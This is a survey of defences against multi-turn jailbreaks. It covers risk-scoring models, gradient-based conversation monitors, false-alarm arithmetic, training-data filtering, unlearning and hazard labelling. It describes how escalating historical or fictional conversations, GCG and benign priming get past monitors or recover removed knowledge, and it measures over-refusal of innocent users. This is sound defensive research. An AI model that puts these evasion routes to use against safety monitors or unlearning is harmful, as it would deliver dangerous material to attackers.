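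In the conversation about the art forger, the innocent reading might be that the user wants to know how museums catch fakes, and the hostile one that the questions have moved from the forger's life to materials on sale today. The model compares the two readings and gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers fully at 1 or 2, gives a cautious, limited answer at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

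The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. To make the sensitive ones, they took single prompts that only look harmful and wrote up to three turns leading up to each. They trained the model first on worked examples, then with reinforcement learning. The penalty for a risk score one point too low was twice the penalty for a score one point too high.

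The table shows the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks on harmful requests, and the average share of harmless prompts that the model fully answered in two over-refusal tests. STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety, was the strongest of the rival defences.

| Defence | Attacks succeed | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
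| Self-reminders, adapted to conversations | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, worked examples only | 29.0% | 90.1% |
| TRACE, full training | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR blocked many attacks but failed to answer nearly half of the harmless prompts. Self-reminders had a similar side effect, which the TombRaider experiments did not measure. TRACE blocked many more attacks and answered about as many harmless prompts as the undefended model. It was also reasonably effective against two attacks that were not in its training data, which succeeded on 20.0% and 19.2% of requests. STAIR did better than TRACE only against Crescendo, which succeeded on 10.0% of requests with STAIR and 14.2% with TRACE, a difference of five requests out of 120.

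Persistent attackers can still succeed. In a separate test with AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-message attack that develops its own strategies, 11.7% of requests succeeded within three attempts and 38.3% within ten. Miah and colleagues also warn that attackers who know the list of 11 signs could write messages that avoid them, or try to manipulate the written analysis.

The list also creates a problem for people with honest academic purposes. If a historian explains why she is asking about poisons, the model may treat her explanation as a sign of manipulation because it looks just like an academic pretext. The innocent reading is meant to prevent a refusal in such cases, but the over-refusal tests use single prompts, so they can't show whether it works over a long conversation.

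Miah and colleagues report that the model found signs of manipulation at 85% of turns by the seventh turn of an attack, and at almost none in innocent conversations. They conclude that it reacts to manipulation rather than to sensitive subjects. To support that conclusion, the comparison would have to include innocent conversations about sensitive subjects, and the paper does not say that it did. The ordinary conversations in the training data avoided such subjects.

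### A detector that fails on real conversations

A monitor with access to the model's parameters can use internal signals instead of judging the text. GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how the parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. For harmful prompts, these changes tend to point in a similar direction. The score for a text x is

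$$S(x) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x),\, g_{\text{unsafe}}\big),$$

where L is the loss on "Sure", the gradient ∇ gives the direction of change for a selected set of parameters, and $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average gradient for known harmful prompts. A score close to 1 means that the two directions nearly coincide.

Sheta and colleagues extended GradSafe to conversations by scoring several consecutive user messages together and taking the highest score in the conversation. They tested it on 537 jailbreaks written by people. Scoring three messages at a time separated these almost perfectly from 183 innocent synthetic conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel, with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chat logs.

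The practical consequences were much worse than those two figures suggest. An alarm threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged about 91% of the real ones. Some of the WildChat conversations contain jailbreak templates, so a few of these alarms may have been justified, but the templates are unlikely to explain such a high rate. The synthetic conversations were too tidy to represent real ones, in which users ask ambiguous questions and talk about upsetting things.

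On Llama 3.1, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 with one message at a time to 0.74 with all the messages together, probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal. On Qwen2.5, using all the messages worked best, but the AUROC was still only 0.59. So a detector's results on one model don't reliably predict how well it would work on another.

GradSafe did worst on Crescendo. Given three messages at a time, it scored successful attacks lower than ordinary conversations, for an AUROC of 0.31. Sheta and colleagues found that these attacks open with informational, historical, fictional or policy questions in neutral, formal language. The harmful material typically appears in the model's reply, which GradSafe never receives. Llama Guard also did far worse than chance when the team gave it only the user's messages, although its developers designed it to check replies as well.

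*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) trained guard models to read only the user's messages, compressed into a list, to save computation. With a bulleted list, Qwen3Guard detected 93.8% of unsafe SafeDialBench conversations, up from 54.9%, while reading about 95% less text. With a numbered list, it detected only 33.6%, so its judgments must depend on the list's formatting as well as on what the user said. Llama Guard's detection rate fell from 75.1% to about 24% with either kind of list.

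THRD benefited greatly from the conversation history because it used a language model to interpret the conversation and also assessed the replies. Giving more text to a detector built for single prompts evidently does not bring the same benefit.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let π be the share of conversations that are attacks. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

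$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the shares of attacks and of innocent conversations that the monitor flags.

In a hypothetical example, users hold a million conversations about history, of which 1 in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 85% of attacks and flags 1% of innocent conversations. The monitor catches 85 of the 100 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent conversations. Only 85 of its 10,084 alarms, or about 0.8%, are correct.

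Researchers rarely see this effect because their test sets contain a much higher proportion of attacks than ordinary use probably does. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), which covers attacks with an academic or historical framing, trains its detectors on 98,626 conversations, 49% of them jailbreaks. The table shows how precision would change if attacks became rarer and a monitor's error rates stayed the same.

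| Monitor | 1 in 2 is an attack | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (85% caught, 1% flagged) | 98.8% | 46% | 0.8% |
| SpecGuard's rates in Chinese (98.4%, 2.8%) | 97.2% | 26% | 0.4% |
| SpecGuard's rates in English (96.9%, 10.7%) | 90.1% | 8% | 0.1% |

The true share of attacks among history conversations is unknown, and SpecGuard's error rates would probably change in ordinary use. SafeDialBench consists of jailbreak dialogues, so the conversations it counts as innocent are mostly failed attacks. A monitor might raise fewer false alarms on real history lessons, or it might flag dark subjects that the benchmark doesn't cover.

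For half the alarms in the invented example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0085%. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor is this reliable would take about 35,000 innocent conversations with no false alarms. The gradient study's 2,000 WildChat conversations are a large sample for this area of research, but far too small to show this.

A provider can reduce the problem by checking in stages. A fast monitor could read every conversation and pass the suspicious 1% to a slower one like THRD, whose delay would then affect few users. If the second monitor had the same invented error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 72 attacks and 100 innocent conversations would remain, and 42% of the final alarms would be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a detailed conversation about poison gas is likely to cause errors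 in both monitors.

The response to an alarm matters just as much. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a slightly more general answer, as with TRACE's middle option, whereas THRD's permanent refusal ends the conversation. An alarm is also useless if the service ignores it, as ChatGPT did in the Time Bandit tests. The tests of THRD and TRACE used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they do not measure the safeguards around a large commercial service.

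### Teachers, historians and other innocent users

False alarms are unlikely to fall evenly on all users. Suppose that 5% of history conversations concern murder, war or terrorism, and that all the false alarms come from this group. A false-alarm rate of 1% across all history conversations would then mean a rate of 20% in conversations on these subjects. A historian of chemical warfare who held 50 such conversations a year could expect ten interruptions.

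These users can also resemble attackers in the order of their questions. A school lesson on the gunpowder plot naturally begins with the people involved, moves on to what they did and ends with a comparison to the present. "Could it happen today?" is an ordinary question in a history class, but TombRaider also turns towards present-day harm at this point.

The published tests provide little evidence of how these defences handle harmless conversations about violent history. THRD's over-refusal test uses single prompts from XSTest, on which THRD raised the refusal rate from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen2.5 and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama 3. Ma and colleagues traced most of the false alarms to single words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. A conversation about an assassination would contain many such words, and one refusal would end it. Single-prompt tests cannot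 measure that risk. TRACE's training included 600 sensitive but harmless conversations, but its published over-refusal scores also come from single prompts. WildChat contains real conversations on difficult subjects, but Sheta and colleagues did not report a separate false-alarm rate for history.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to the comparison historians would need. It pairs 600 ActorAttack attacks with conversations about the same person and topic that, according to the paper, lack the harmful intent. The paired conversations come from a set of 1,680 in SafeMTData, a collection that accompanies ActorAttack. The SpecGuard experiments, however, treat 1,680 conversations from SafeMTData as attacks. The matching number and origin suggest the two teams gave opposite labels to the same conversations, although the sets may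 differ. If they are the same, at least one paper's results don't measure what the paper claims.

A better test would use pairs of conversations that begin identically, perhaps with questions about the art forger's life and methods. One would end with a request for a museum label explaining how experts exposed him, and the other with a request for a method that would fool experts now. History teachers, curators and novelists could supply the harmless endings from their own work. The monitor should let both conversations run until they diverge, then block only the second. Researchers should also report the turn at which the monitor intervened in each conversation, because a monitor that stops both at the second question would catch every attack but also block legitimate historical research.

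## Removing the knowledge from the model

If a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, an attack should fail even if no monitor recognises it while it is happening. Developers can try to achieve this by filtering the text before the model is trained on it, or through unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge or abilities.

### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering dangerous biology out of training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with the filter and some without.

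To build the filter, they had Llama 3.3 70B extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* says the list has about 6,000 terms and was used to search over 400 million documents. The strict filter deletes every document that contains at least two of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version passes the flagged documents in the last stage, the final 50 billion tokens, to a small classifier and keeps those classified as harmless. These were nearly half of the flagged documents, so deletions in that stage fell from 9.36% to 4.96%.

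The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions on subjects close to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on this version. When models could see all the options, filtering reduced their scores less than circuit breakers did. The team found no loss of general ability in tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

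Filtering's main advantage was that it was hard to undo. When the team then trained the models on hazardous biology text, the filtered ones resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. Circuit breakers soon failed even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. They think the hazardous documents may be harder to get than the computing power, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

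Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The team asked 1,000 questions based on biology papers, with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made them worse at this, but no defence withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt.

This limit matters less for TombRaider than for some other attacks, because its user relies on the target model for the facts. A filtered model with no other source might have little to reveal. But a model that can search the web can find the missing account and add it to its own input.

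#### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document is wasteful if only one sentence in it is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. A classifier marks the medical tokens, and training leaves them out of the loss:

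$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the marked tokens as context but gets no practice in predicting them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the stricter version of token filtering left the model about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing power by a factor of only about 30. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. Both methods worked better on larger models, although the largest was still small by current standards.

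Models can still learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of their training data. After the same refusal training, models trained with the stricter token filter refused medical questions twice as often as unfiltered models, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different parts of a filtered subject.

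#### What developers have reported

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then trained models from scratch. On a test of harmful knowledge, filtering cut the models' advantage over random guessing by 33%, and the models kept their useful abilities. For example, if guessing scores 25%, a model that would have scored 40% without filtering would score 35% with it.

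Other developers say they filter their training data but publish few details. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists hateful content, violence and the same four kinds of weapon among the material OpenAI filters out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports filtering for these weapons. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves harm-specific detection for future training.

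O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no developer had given precise details of what its filter removed, how much it removed, or how well it worked. Stella Biderman, a member of the team, told Fortune (2025) that companies keep these details secret because of competition and copyright concerns. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model that fails to describe a dangerous method lacks the knowledge or contains it but does not output it.

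### Unlearning and its tests

Retraining a large model whenever somebody finds dangerous text in its data would be very expensive. Unlearning methods start from the finished model instead. A widely used one, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text and tries to leave the rest alone. It minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2,$$

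where $h_\theta(x)$ is the representation of text x in the model being changed, $h_0(x)$ is the representation in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α set the strength of the two parts. Nothing in this formula checks whether the knowledge has gone from the parameters. The model might still have it but be unable to use it in the usual way.

The standard test asks multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and a score near 25% counts as success. A stricter test measures how much text the model needs to relearn the material, because a suppressed fact may return quickly, while a fact that has been removed should take a lot of text to teach again. Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. The RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens than the model trained with the stricter token filter, and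 1.5 times fewer than the model trained with document filtering.

Changing the form of the question can also reveal knowledge that remains in the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers. Qwen2.5-14B answered 42.7% of the hazardous questions correctly before RMU and 8.4% after. But unlike a wrong multiple-choice letter, a wrong written answer may still contain a working detail. On 142 questions whose correct answer would help somebody act, 38.7% of the RMU model's replies contained specific details such as procedures or quantities, compared with 88.7% of the original model's. These figures may overstate the danger, because only one of three AI judges had to flag a reply for it to count, and the details could be false.

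#### A test with several turns

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya's *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026) extended the WMDP test by attacking the models with jailbreaks before asking the hazardous questions, and by adding safe questions on closely related topics, 100 each in biology and cybersecurity. It applied five unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, another open model.

The multi-turn attack is a scripted version of Crescendo. Four turns lead up to the subject, and the fifth contains the multiple-choice question word for word. The comparison attack is GCG, which needs access to the model's parameters. The table gives the share of biology questions answered correctly.

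| Model and method | Hazardous, asked directly | After GCG | After Crescendo | Safe related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 69.1% | Not reported | Not reported | 100% |
| Llama-3, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 26% |
| Llama-3, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 25.0% | 48% |
| Llama-3, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 25.3% | 36% |
| Llama-3, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 24.7% | 29% |
| Llama-3, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 24.7% | 38% |
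| Zephyr, original | 65.9% | Not reported | Not reported | 98% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 26.1% | 47% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 54.1% | 28% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 24.7% | 26% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 33.5% | 67% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 29.6% | 36% |

GCG recovered much of the lost accuracy in most cases, so the knowledge was still in the models. Crescendo raised the score in only two of the twenty combinations of model, method and subject, and one of those increases was less than two points. The other was for Zephyr with ELM, a method that trains the model to write about the subject like a novice. Crescendo restored about 70% of the accuracy that unlearning had taken away in that case.

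The same model also recovered suppressed knowledge without any attack. Its score on hazardous questions rose from 26.6% to 55.8% when Diamant and colleagues put ordinary school and college biology questions, with their answers, before each one. Putting other hazardous questions first raised it only to 39.7%. Harmless talk about a subject can bring back suppressed knowledge, much as Ding and colleagues suppose historical talk does. In biology, however, the effect was clear in only one of the ten unlearned models.

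Crescendo's failures elsewhere are weak evidence that the models had lost any knowledge. Many of the scores are almost exactly 25%, which is what a model would get by choosing the same letter every time. Some of the models may instead have become unable to handle long inputs. Diamant and colleagues do not report how the original models performed after the same four turns, which would show how much the conversation itself affects the scores. The script also adapts very little, replacing at most two turns.

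The losses on safe questions are a serious problem for unlearning. RMU reduced Zephyr's score on MMLU, a broad test of 57 subjects, by only one percentage point, but cut its score on the related safe questions from 98% to 47%. Some of that drop may reflect a lost ability to guess the answers rather than lost knowledge of biology. The safe questions, written by GPT-5.2, were meant to require expert knowledge, but two fairly small models answered nearly all of them correctly, so the right options may have been easy to spot.

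### Labelling instead of deleting

In the conclusion of the TombRaider paper, Ding and colleagues call for filtering, but they also suggest an alternative to deletion. Developers could annotate harmful knowledge during pretraining so that the model learns to distinguish material it keeps for legitimate purposes, such as historical context, from material it should never use to fulfil a request. Ding and colleagues did not test this idea.

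Related methods already exist. Lee and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Korbak and colleagues reduced undesirable output by putting special tokens before training text according to a quality score. Lee and colleagues' own method is closer to the proposal. They took finished chat models, resumed pretraining on biology papers, and inserted a special token before each sentence whose hazard score was above a set level. At the setting they used for most of their tests, they marked 40.5% of the sentences.

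They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions to give the hazardous answer when the special token comes before it. For 500 of the same questions, they also trained it to refuse when the token is absent. The public service never inserts the token, so users should get the refusal. The table compares the method with ordinary refusal training and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B. The general score combines biology, virology and subjects outside science.

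| Training | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General score |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Labels and refusals | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusals only | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Refusal training alone blocked more hazardous answers but also made the model refuse many harmless questions. When answering in writing, the labelled model still refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, while the model given only refusal training refused 48.2%. Teaching the model what it must refuse evidently helped it refuse more selectively.

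The labels account for only part of the gain. Lee and colleagues combined safety S, the share of hazardous accuracy removed, and usefulness U, the share of virology accuracy kept, into one score, 2SU/(S + U). The full method scored 0.831, and fine-tuning without any labels in the text scored 0.701. Ding and colleagues suggest annotation as an alternative to relying solely on costly fine-tuning, but Lee and colleagues' full method needs both annotation and fine-tuning.

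The method also keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model and offers no protection once somebody has the model's parameters. Its main tests use single questions, so they don't show whether a gradual conversation could get past the refusal. Lee and colleagues did not label text from the start of pretraining. Labeling also poses a problem for historians, because each label applies to a sentence, while the harm depends on why somebody wants it.

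### What a filter would do to history

Accounts of past crimes, epidemics and wars are much harder to filter than specialist papers. A strict filter deletes too much. For example, an article about John Snow, the doctor who traced a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854, could easily contain two terms from a list that includes "pathogen". O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss in subjects other than biology, but a broad average might not show the loss of a small part of history, just as MMLU scores did not show the damage to related biology in Diamant and colleagues' tests. A better test would be to ask a filtered model harmless questions, written by historians, about the history of medicine, crime and war.

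A milder filter keeps the articles and perhaps the harmful details in them. Repetition makes this worse. Suppose that a filter catches 95% of the documents that contain a particular detail, and that its errors are independent. The chance that it removes all n copies is

$$P(\text{all removed}) = 0.95^n.$$

If a filter catches each description of a method with 95% probability, independently of the others, it has about an 86% chance of removing every copy of a detail that appears in three specialist papers. For a famous method described in 900 books and web pages, that chance is practically zero, and about 45 descriptions would remain. The extraction experiments by Carlini and colleagues suggest that models store little of what occurs only a few times, so a filter can miss some rare text but has to remove nearly every description of a well-known story.

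Filtering tokens could remove only the procedure from the story of a crime and keep the rest. That might work for a poisoner's biography with one paragraph of chemistry, but it would not work for an account of Victor Lustig, the con man who "sold" the Eiffel Tower in 1925, because explaining how he won the buyer's trust also explains how to run the con.

Even after a perfect deletion, a capable model could work out the missing step from harmless facts. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. Their own models and those of O'Brien and colleagues were too small to show whether a much stronger model could reconstruct a technical procedure. This is a practical concern with TombRaider, because ordinary textbooks may contain much of what a model needs to modernise an old method.

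Where filtering works, the provider can still give selected users access to the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model can use documents in its prompt, so a company could give vetted researchers a version connected to a restricted library. A historian of biological warfare could then work with the full record, while the public version would not have it. The company would have to decide who qualifies, and students and novelists might well be excluded.

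### Which harms removal could prevent

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, from propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. They suggest that filtering works for the former but not the latter. Applied to the kinds of harm in the TombRaider tests, the distinction gives roughly these prospects:

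| Kind of harm | What the model needs | Prospects for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology and similar technical fields | Rare, exact facts | Plausible, at some cost to related science |
| Methods from famous crimes | Facts that many sources retell | Poor without deleting much of the history |
| Malware | Programming skill, sometimes with facts about particular flaws | Partial at best |
| Fraud | Persuasive writing and knowledge of how people and institutions behave | Very poor |
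| Hate speech | Ordinary language and common prejudices | Very poor |

Experiments on toxic text support the bottom row. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on less harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training, perhaps because a model needs some experience of abuse to recognise it. GPT-4o fits this pattern. OpenAI had filtered hateful content out of its training data, yet TombRaider succeeded in every hate speech attempt against it within three rounds. A model that can explain a propaganda poster from the 1930s already has most of the knowledge it needs to write a new one, although OpenAI's filter may also have missed a great deal and the annotators may have been lenient.
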